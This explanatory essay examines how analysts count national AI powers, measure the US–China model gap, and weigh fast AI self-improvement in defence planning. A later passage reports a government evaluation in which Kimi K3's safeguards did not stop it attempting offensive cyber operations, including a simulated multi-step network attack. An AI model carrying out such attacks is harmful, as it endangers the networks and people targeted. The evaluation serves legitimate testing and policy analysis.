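# How strategic analysts model AI powers, and whether fast AI self-improvement belongs in national planning

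## The questions planners ask and the terms they need

Governments plan armed forces, power stations and alliances ten to thirty years ahead. A warship ordered today may still be at sea in the 2050s. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes within months. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, tracks the length of software task that the company's models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In March 2024 its best model could complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was twelve hours. Anthropic estimates that the figure now doubles roughly every four months. At that pace it would double thirty times in ten years, which would multiply the twelve hours by about a billion. The trend may well slow long before then, and no planner would budget on that number,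 but it isn't obvious what number to use instead.

Planners keep asking national security analysts three questions. How many states will be AI powers over the coming decades, and how strong will each be? Will two of them compete, or many? Should official plans allow for AI that speeds up its own development, so that years of progress happen within months? The answers depend on one another. If AI did speed up its own development, a lead of a few months might become impossible to close, or it might vanish as soon as the methods leaked. Either way, an earlier count of the powers would be out of date.

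### The basic terms

An AI power is a state that meets some test of AI strength. Analysts have to name the test, because different tests give different lists of states. Very few states host developers of the most capable models, while many more have enough computing capacity to run good models built by others. A middle power, such as Canada, has real AI resources but no developer of the most capable models.

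Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Planners care about it because governments can count physical hardware and block its export. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had postponed releases because it lacked advanced chips. The United States had meanwhile tightened its rules on data centres that rent capacity to Chinese companies.

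The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. The best public model in late 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but the true frontier is somewhat ahead of it, since companies use new models internally before they release them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. A ministry analyst normally sees only the public frontier. Lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, and analysts usually give it in months.

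An open-weight model, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough compute can then run it. On 3 December 2026, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model that isn't Chinese, 177 days behind. Open weights make it harder to count AI powers, because a state that could never train such a model can still use one, and the developer cannot take it back.

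AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human experts at most or all cognitive work. One such system could do the jobs of a patent lawyer, a chip designer and an intelligence analyst, each about as well as a good human. The definition is not settled. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd at RAND, an American policy research institute, defines it more loosely, as human-level or better cognition across a wide variety of tasks. In RAND's *AGI Rideout*, a 2026 podcast, the political scientist Karl Mueller adds that such AI could do much of its own improvement with little human involvement, though he does not insist on any one wording. Anyone who includes self-improvement in the definition has partly answered the planners' third question before looking at any evidence.

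Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human experts at most or all cognitive work. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota illustrate it with the phrase "country of geniuses in a data centre", borrowed from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their report came out of a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian institute, and Canada's Privy Council Office held in Ottawa in March 2025. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so in a recent American document the term may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

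Polarity is the number of leading powers in a system. The Cold War was bipolar, with two. *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, refers to the "unipolar moment" of the 1990s, when the United States was the only leading power after the Soviet Union collapsed. Europe before 1914, with several great powers, was multipolar. When counting AI powers, it is easy to confuse states with companies. If three American firms had all the most advanced AI, the system would be unipolar in terms of states, even though several companies were competing.

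Analysts can avoid drawing a line between leading and lesser powers by computing an effective number of powers, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of some resource. Suppose three states hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of the world's compute. The squared shares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, so the effective number of powers is about 2.2. The system is closer to a contest between two states than among three. Analysts say a state has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is so large that it can impose its will on all its rivals.

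### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. AI research involves picking a question, writing code, running an experiment on a bank of chips, reading the result and deciding what to try next. Once AI does some of these tasks well, a laboratory runs more experiments, its next model is better or arrives sooner, and that model takes over more of the work. The loop may still not accelerate, because new ideas may get harder to find and experiments may have to wait for chips. In that case, each round would improve the AI without making progress faster and faster. Fast self-improvement means the strong version, in which the loop produces years of AI progress in months.

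Analysts who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define the term differently. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in mid-2026 that it had not yet reached that point. At RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, apply the term once AI systems begin to contribute to their own improvement. By that definition, it has arguably begun, since several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code. But Sarma and colleagues also find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

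The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of rapid machine self-improvement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument is weakest in moving from better machines to an explosion. An explosion requires each new machine to be enough of an improvement and to be built quickly enough, and Good's definition does not establish either condition.

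Good also thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but they didn't. The error counts against Good's sense of timing but does little to weaken the argument, because "if we build this machine, an explosion follows" is a conditional claim, while "we will probably build it by 2000" is a forecast. Planners often encounter the same distinction, usually under less clear names.

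### Forecasts, scenarios, planning assumptions and contingency plans

A forecast gives a probability. A scenario is a worked-out possible future that planners use to test their plans, with no claim that it is the likeliest one. A planning assumption is a statement about the future that officials take as true when they allocate money and forces. A contingency plan sets out what they will do if something happens, and it works best with a trigger, an observation agreed in advance that sets off the response. Here is fast self-improvement in each form, with invented figures:

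| Product | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Forecast | "There is a 10 percent chance that AI research runs ten times faster by 2032." |
| Scenario | "Suppose it happens in 2029, inside one American company. What does China do in the first month?" |
| Planning assumption | "The fleet plan to 2045 takes it that AI progress stays near its 2025 pace." |
| Contingency plan | "If two outside evaluators confirm a tenfold speed-up, ministers meet within 48 hours and open the prepared options." |

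The most common mistake is to read scenarios as forecasts. Three of the Ottawa workshop's five scenarios for 2030 contain superintelligence, but that does not make superintelligence 60 percent likely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that they chose the scenarios to bring out neglected risks, and they included a stall in AI progress even though they think it unlikely. They ask readers to set likelihood aside for a while and consider what would follow from each scenario.

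Planning assumptions are harder to spot, because officials often never write them down. In the 1990s, CNAS recounts, the conventional wisdom in Washington held that China would become a responsible member of the international community once the world economy had absorbed it. Anyone who relied on that view to decide what forces the country needed was making a planning assumption, though few people would have called it one. Likewise, the drafters of a thirty-year fleet plan that never mentions AI have assumed that AI will leave naval warfare roughly as it is. Strategies for AI also rely on assumptions. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) sorts American options into seven basic strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each depends on unresolved assumptions.

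Planners need much less confidence in fast self-improvement to justify contingency plans than to build a budget around it. Chessen proposes that the United States keep its options open, and in the newsletter *Import AI 473*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) includes "break-glass plans" for crises in a list of things to fund. A ministry could put the chance of fast self-improvement at one in ten, leave it out of its budget assumptions, and still sensibly pay to prepare responses in case it happens.

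Much of the argument over AI in national plans comes from confusing these products with one another. Mitre and Predd accept human-level AI as a technically credible possibility and call it an unacceptable risk to assume otherwise. That is a reason to run scenarios and prepare responses, but a sceptic may hear a demand to rebuild the defence budget around AGI. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* starts from the position that nobody can know AI's exact path and that policymakers should weigh competing strategies with this in mind, but its title invites the same misreading.

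### Who does the work

Intelligence agencies, defence ministries, research institutes and government foresight units do strategic analysis of AI powers. In the United States, the government's share of this work shrank in 2025.

The best-known product of the intelligence agencies was Global Trends, an American series that began in 1997. A new report came out every four or five years and looked fifteen to twenty years ahead, according to Paul Pillar's article *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. The Strategic Futures Group wrote the reports within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies. ODNI eliminated the group in August 2025. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* says that the group pushed a partisan agenda and that its draft of the next report broke professional standards of analysis. Pillar sees the group's elimination as censorship. Outsiders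 can't check either account because the draft is unpublished.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall led from its founding in 1973 until 2015, did this work. A net assessment compares rivals' long-run strengths and weaknesses, and leaders use it before they choose a strategy. Marshall's staff assessed where the military competition between the United States and the Soviet Union stood, where it was heading, and where each side had the advantage. Unlike an intelligence service, which studies the adversary, a net assessor must study the home side just as closely, as an article on the U.S. Space Force website points out. For AI, an analyst who counts China's chips must also ask, for instance, whether American power grids can supply the country's planned data centres. RAND's *Net Technical Assessment* adapts the method to single technologies. Its steps are to describe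 the state of the art, rank the countries, and identify the military uses that matter.

The office had about a dozen staff and some $20 million a year for research. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure in March 2025, in a memo that Breaking Defense (2025) obtained. He brought it back that October with a smaller budget, though the Department of Defense (2026) still puts the net assessment post under former positions in its August list of key officials.

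Research institutes now publish much of the work on AGI and national security. Mitre and Predd's group at RAND began in December 2023 by asking how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. Its successor, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, has run hundreds of "Day After" games, in which officials and executives play through a crisis that advanced AI has caused. Philanthropic gifts pay for part of the center's work. Some of the donors also fund work on AI risk, although RAND states that donors have no influence over findings. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) argue for a European preparedness plan in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, written for RAND and the Centre for Future Generations.

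Foresight units are small government teams that help the rest of the civil service think about the long run. Policy Horizons Canada is one, and its staff ran two of the discussion groups at the Ottawa workshop.

All of these bodies depend on evidence held by a few companies. The evaluator METR got unusual access to one of them when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster. A ministry analyst will therefore have trouble checking the reasoning.

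### The position in December 2026

The leading AI developers are American. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the frontier by about three to nine months, depending on the estimate. AI does a growing share of AI research, though people still direct it. METR, quoted in The Indian Express, found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, mostly because of AI.

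## Counting the AI powers and measuring the gap between them

In December 2026 there are one, two, five or about thirty AI powers, depending on the test. Two analysts with the same data can therefore honestly disagree when they brief their ministers, with one describing a unipolar world and the other a world of many AI powers.

### Four tests, four lists

Hosting a developer at the frontier is the hardest test, and only the United States clearly passes it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and chips, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of that index came from the United States. But Epoch credits the models of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, to Britain as well. An analyst who accepts this would count Britain, but not China, as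 a second frontier state.

China counts as an AI power if the test is being within a year of the frontier, and more states qualify under looser tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University, counts "notable" models. For 2025 it lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. A model can qualify through historical importance or citations, so a state can be on the list without being near the frontier. A state can also be near the frontier with few models on the list. France has only one entry, but in March 2026 its developer Mistral was only 8 points behind China's DeepSeek on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes.

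Hosting an AI data centre of any size is a much easier test to pass. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), looked at where nine large cloud companies rent out AI chips and found such sites in only about thirty countries. Most of those sites are small compared with the American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. By that estimate, only the United States and China would meet a threshold of a tenth of the world's compute, and China would barely meet it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to rank high in traditional supercomputing, now play marginal roles.

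The United States has 5,427 data centres, or 45 percent of the world total, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. That is far below its share of AI compute, because the count gives a modest site for ordinary business software the same weight as a giant AI cluster. AI sites also vary widely in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the AI capacity of the largest one, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

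Counting states that control a step in chip production as AI powers adds some that fail the frontier test. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Japan has the toolmaker Tokyo Electron. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. The United States designs most of the chips and has three of the top toolmakers. China makes AI chips too, but it hardly controls a step in their production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

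These states mostly have the power to deny technology to others. The Dutch government can help stop another country from making advanced chips, but that doesn't give the Netherlands a frontier model. Using this power is also expensive. China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025 and more than 40 percent of Tokyo Electron's in its 2025 fiscal year, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

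The last test, wide use of AI, reverses the ranking. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cites Stanford figures that put adoption at 61 percent in Singapore, 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 28 percent in the United States, which ranks 24th. Those figures describe the civilian economy. For armed forces, analysts have to work from individual cases. The United States uses AI for intelligence and planning, and China is fielding autonomous drones and adding drone swarms to its doctrine. Ukraine, which has no frontier developer but uses AI-equipped drones in combat every day, would pass a test of military use and fail the other three.

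### When a company's model counts as its state's power

Companies own almost everything on these lists. Industry produced over 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, and at the end of that year five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. An analyst who counts this as American power has to assume that the US government can use it.

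That assumption failed in at least one case. Anthropic was the first company to run frontier models on classified American government networks, and in July 2025 it had a $200 million Pentagon contract. The Cipher Brief reports that talks then broke down because Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never put on an American firm, and Anthropic sued. The American armed forces could not rely on Anthropic's models for those two uses, even though the models count toward the United States' total in every ranking.

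Chinese companies probably have less room to refuse. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Alibaba and Tencent are under heavy government oversight and have legal obligations tied to state investment. The article concludes that China could put its technology sector to work for its military immediately, while the United States would have to pass a bill first. This seems too strong, because since 1950 the Defense Production Act has let American presidents make companies put defence orders first. Companies compelled by law to help a military also may not do it very well.

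One workable rule is to count a model toward a state's strength if the state could keep using it for the purpose in question over the objections of the company or its home government. Under this rule, Gemini would add little to Britain's strength in a dispute with Washington. An open-weight model would count for any state with the chips to run it, though the state would have no claim on the next version.

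*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) expresses a similar idea as a ratio. It divides the compute that a state controls itself by all the compute the state can draw on, and does the same for frontier models. If a state can draw on five units of compute, but four are in data centres that a foreign company can switch off, its score is 0.2. Clancy and Naugle compare this with air power, where a country that flies aircraft it cannot build depends on its supplier. To measure strength, they would count total compute and the frontier models a state has in the current generation, in the last three and in all generations. They call these measures notional for now.

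### The effective number of powers

A list treats a state with 10 percent of the world's compute and a state with 72 percent as equals. The effective number of powers corrects for this:

N = 1/Σs²

Here s is a state's share, and Σ means the sum over all states. With shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the squares add up to 0.54 and N is about 1.9. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, they add up to 0.38 and N is about 2.6. Squaring gives large shares most of the weight, so ten states with 1 percent each would add only 0.001 to the sum.

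Epoch's October 2026 estimate puts the United States at 72 percent, China at 10 percent and everyone else at 18 percent. The way the 18 percent is divided hardly affects N, which would be 1.8 if a single state held all of it and 1.9 if many states shared it.

The choice of resource matters more. An analyst could use Epoch AI's older data on the performance of large chip clusters, use Stanford's count of notable models, or look only at what the leading developers have. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese labs, even including chips that the Chinese labs rent abroad.

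| Resource | Shares (percent) | N |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute installed since 2022 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | US 72, China 10, others 18 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Performance of AI chip clusters (Epoch AI, May 2025) | US 75, China 15, others 10 | 1.7 |
| Notable models released in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | US 56, China 34, South Korea 6, four others about 1 each | 2.3 |
| Compute of leading labs, US and China only (ChinaTalk, December 2026) | US 94, China 6 | 1.1 |

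The world is nearly unipolar by lab compute and slightly more than bipolar by number of notable models. Much of the second result comes from counting minor models the same as major ones, so lab compute is a more reliable measure for planners who care about the frontier.

N also leaves out information that planners need. Shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent give almost the same N as the current compute shares, but the runner-up has more than a quarter of the leader's compute in the first case and about a seventh in the second. Analysts should report the runner-up's share alongside N. The table also doesn't show that the world became more multipolar between May 2025 and October 2026, although N went up, because China's share is lower in the later figures and the two datasets cover different things.

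National compute shares also have problems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a machine's location doesn't settle who uses it, because customers can rent it from another continent. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI, so a national share is a better guide to how much AI a country could run than to how good its best model is. The unit also makes a small difference. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 percent measured in gigawatts of power. Less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work, so measuring in gigawatts overstates the share of a country that has to rely on them.

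### How far behind is China?

Most of the work on measuring relative strength compares the same two countries. Analysts express the gap in months or as a percentage, and months are easier to interpret.

Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, in data that run to December 2025. The fourteen-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch calculates the lag for each day as the time since the best American model last had a score equal to or lower than that of the best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal.

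This method measures how long ago the United States had the capabilities China has now. Planners usually want to know how long China will need to reach the current US level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) treats these as separate quantities. They are equal only if China takes as long to make the same progress as the United States did. They differ if progress is accelerating or if China can copy US work.

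The US government makes its own estimate. CAISI (2026), its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, in which students who sit different questions can still get comparable marks. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

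p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. If its ability is two units higher, it succeeds 88 percent of the time. CAISI fitted the ability and difficulty scores to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's ability matched that of GPT-5, an American model that was then eight months old.

The gap varies widely around the average, depending on the subject. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a set of hard cybersecurity challenges they scored 32 and 71 percent, and on an unpublished software engineering test they scored 44 and 78. A planner would therefore need a different lag for cyberattacks than for mathematics.

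Other estimates from 2026 are mostly a little shorter. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Raschka's December figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months, ChinaTalk estimates six to seven for China as a whole, and Tom's Hardware gives up to nine. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. "Open-weight" and "Chinese" are overlapping groups, and the lag for one good model can be much shorter than an average over years. I would not read a trend into the differences between these sources.

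Percentage estimates of the gap are less reliable. Stanford HAI compares scores on Arena. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for a "performance gap" that averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) comes from China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Tom's Hardware quotes an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

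| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arena scores (Stanford HAI) | March 2026 | 2.7% (1,503 against 1,464) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence (in *China narrows the AI gap*) | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% |
| Artificial Analysis index (Tom's Hardware) | November 2026 | 28% (65 against 47) |

Most of the jump in China's measured gap, from 3 percent to 28 percent in a few weeks, comes from the difference in scales. American companies also released strong new models that autumn, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese scores. On Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. By the chess formula, a lead of 39 points means that voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Expressing that lead as 2.7 percent adds no information, because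 the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing the votes.

Results for Kimi K3, the Chinese model that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, show how much the measured gap depends on the task. K3 beat the leading American models in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), which led Axios to title an article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American government institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In tests on 41 recent flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, K3 never took over the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. Both results are sound, but neither is strong evidence about the overall gap.

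Official reports and composite indexes go beyond model scores. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, makes the qualitative judgement that Chinese developers narrowed the gap with the leading American models through 2024. That judgement was already about a year old when the report came out. Harvard's Belfer Center scored 25 countries on AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology in its *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (2025), and the United States came first in all five fields.

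A composite index has to weight its parts, and the weights can decide the ranking. Suppose state A scores 90 for research and 30 for chips, while state B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A wins by 60 to 55. If chips count twice as much as research, B wins by 57 to 50. Data can't settle which weights are right, because that depends on what the planner wants the strength for. A state that leads in every part, as the United States does in the Belfer index, ranks first under any weights, but the ranking of middle powers depends much more on the weights chosen.

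### Strength through adoption

Some scholars think these comparisons measure the wrong thing. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and perhaps AI, shift the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy. This takes decades, and the state that spreads the technology best gains the most, whoever invented it. Ding's main case is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals and other new science-based industries but the United States pulled ahead. Ding attributes this to the large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers the United States trained, who carried new machine methods from one industry to the next.

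The theory implies that analysts should look at technical training and the spread of AI among ordinary firms. It leaves open who is ahead, though readers sometimes take it as an argument that China is winning. China does seem to be aiming at adoption. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI throughout manufacturing, health care and government services, and that their goal is not AGI. But Ding has argued elsewhere that China is much weaker at spreading new technology than at inventing it.

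The Cipher Brief makes a military version of the argument with a shorter horizon, calling a lead of a few months effectively meaningless because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Before a commander can use a new model, it needs clean data, secure computers, links to old command systems, and someone with clear authority to act on its output. Most military AI also needs an internet connection, which an enemy will try to cut early in a war.

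Suppose country A reaches a capability today and its army needs five years to field it. Country B reaches the same capability seven months later, but its army needs only three years. B's army would have the capability in service after 43 months, 17 months before A's. A planner who tracked only the lag between models would have expected A's army to field it first. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, two former officials or institute heads credit Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's former net assessor, with the view that misjudging an enemy's capability is less dangerous than misjudging how well one's own institution can adapt.

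The best reply is that some uses need very little absorption. A cyber unit already works on computers and has networks to attack, so it can start using a better model on the day it gets one, without new doctrine, a procurement programme or a retrained brigade. When the British and American institutes tested K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models succeeded six or seven times in ten. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the designers had built in a path to the goal.

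AI research is similar, since a developer can use a new model straight away, without waiting for an army or an economy to reorganise.

I think both sides are right, but about different uses of AI. The time an army takes to adapt will usually matter more than a seven-month gap between models for drones, logistics and command systems, while in cyber operations and AI research almost all of that gap becomes a real advantage. This is consistent with Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey of more than 100 national security practitioners, who named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats.

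### How the measures mislead

Public tests don't cover unreleased models. Chinese companies seem to hold new models back for less time than American companies do, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. This is one writer's estimate, and it could be too high or too low. Perez points out that China also runs models that outsiders cannot see.

Developers can also make their models look better than they are. DeepSeek V4 appeared to be about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. Moonshot's K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, as scaling01 notes. American companies do this too. In 2025, critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of Llama 4 for leaderboards,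 which Meta disputed. Some tests are also bad. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine popular benchmarks, at rates from 2 to 42 percent. An analyst who can use only one kind of evidence should prefer unpublished tests run by someone who doesn't sell models.

Copying makes the gap harder to measure, because a developer that copies a capability still has it. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model and uses its answers to train another (CNAS, 2026). Chinese developers have done this to American models on a large scale; ChinaTalk describes one campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP estimates that a 16-to-1 compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this by about 6.5 months. That would leave a lead close to the one Epoch observes.

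The evidence behind the 6.5 figure is thin and comes partly from DeepSeek's own published experiments. Some of the difference might also reflect Chinese skill at doing more with fewer chips. ChinaTalk doubts this because labs with more compute can run more experiments and should find more tricks. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If IFP is roughly right, planners need two lags, one of six or seven months for what China can do now and one of about 13 months for what it could do without American models to learn from.

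Compute counts miss chips that nobody declares. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in China in two independent ways, by tracing how chips leave legal supply chains and by studying their resale on the black market. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and they largely do. The result is still very uncertain. Through 2025, smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all China's AI compute. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty about smuggling therefore runs from about 2 to 9 percent of the world's AI compute, a range nearly as large as China's whole estimated share.

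Rented chips also make it harder to assign computing power to countries. If a Chinese lab rents a cluster in Malaysia from a foreign company, the cluster can correctly be counted as Malaysian by location, as the foreign company's by ownership, or as Chinese by use. Counting by use is right for questions about this year's models. For questions about a crisis, it may be wiser to count only the computing power the lab would still have if the owner cut off its access.

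Analysts who distrust all these numbers often point instead to broader resources, such as China's engineers, data or electricity. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that people mistake these for frontier strength. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and power plants cannot make up for missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. These points are convincing for the next year or two, the period Qian has in mind, but less so for a plan that runs to 2045, because twenty years is long enough to build chip factories, and electricity may by then be scarcer than chips.

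## Forecasting whether two powers or many will compete

Analysts have to estimate the number of AI powers in 2035 or 2045 from the forces that change it. They define what counts as an AI power, list the forces that raise or lower the number of states that qualify, and judge which will be stronger over the period. Much of the confusion comes from skipping the definition, because the same trend can raise the number of states that run good AI while lowering the number that build the best.

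### Forces that add powers

An AI capability gets cheaper after a developer first reaches it, because chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods. A state that can't afford this year's best model may be able to afford an equally capable one in a year or two. Open-weight releases speed this up. More states can then run strong AI, but they don't learn how to build the next model.

Stealing a model's weights would do the same for one state alone. The thief would still need chips to run the copy and would have to steal again once it went out of date. Distillation is more useful because the follower ends up with a model it has trained itself. Beijing rejects American accusations of distillation, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. But if the IFP estimate is roughly right, the practice halves China's lag. Distillation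 can't put China ahead, because a leader has no better model to copy.

Chip sales can quickly change countries' shares of AI computing power, and they depend heavily on the US government. In late 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip two generations behind its best. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* cites licensing data showing that Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If each did the work of one H100, they would amount to about 5 percent of Stanford HAI's world total, or roughly half of China's estimated share. But approval doesn't guarantee delivery, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this family to China, after selling $2.4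 billion worth in a single quarter.

Some governments also pay for national models. India backs an open-source project called BharatGen, and Vietnam wants a model that fits its own language and culture, according to the AI Alliance press release *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026). Such models increase the number of states that control their own AI, but so far their sponsors have aimed more at meeting local needs than at matching the best American systems.

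### Forces that remove them

Staying at the frontier gets more expensive even as each fixed capability gets cheaper. A rough formula shows how the two trends combine. Suppose the leader's spending grows by a factor g each year, the cost of any fixed capability falls by a factor d each year, and a follower spends 1/R of what the leader spends. Then

lag in years = ln R / ln(g × d)

The leader's model from L years ago cost 1/g^L as much as its current one, and matching that older model today reduces the cost by a further factor of d^L. The follower can afford to match it when g^L × d^L reaches R.

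If g = 3 and d = 4, which are invented figures, a state that spends a tenth as much as the leader is 11 months behind. A state that spends a sixteenth as much is 13 months behind, which is IFP's estimate for China without distillation. The figures were chosen to agree with IFP, so the match doesn't confirm anything. If the first state keeps its budget flat while the leader's triples every year, it falls about five more months behind each year, and after ten years it is more than five years behind.

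If the leader's spending tripled every year for ten years, it would grow about 59,000-fold, which no economy could pay for. Spending growth therefore has to slow well before 2036, and a middle power whose budget keeps rising could then narrow the gap. Forecasts for 2045 should give more weight than forecasts for 2035 to the forces that spread AI power among more countries.

The need for electricity could either concentrate AI computing in a few countries or spread it among many. Few grids can supply a very large data centre, which favours big countries. But local opposition and delays in the United States also push construction abroad, to places such as Kazakhstan, where electricity is cheap. Kazakhstan has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley". If that goes ahead, the country will host a lot of compute but won't necessarily control it.

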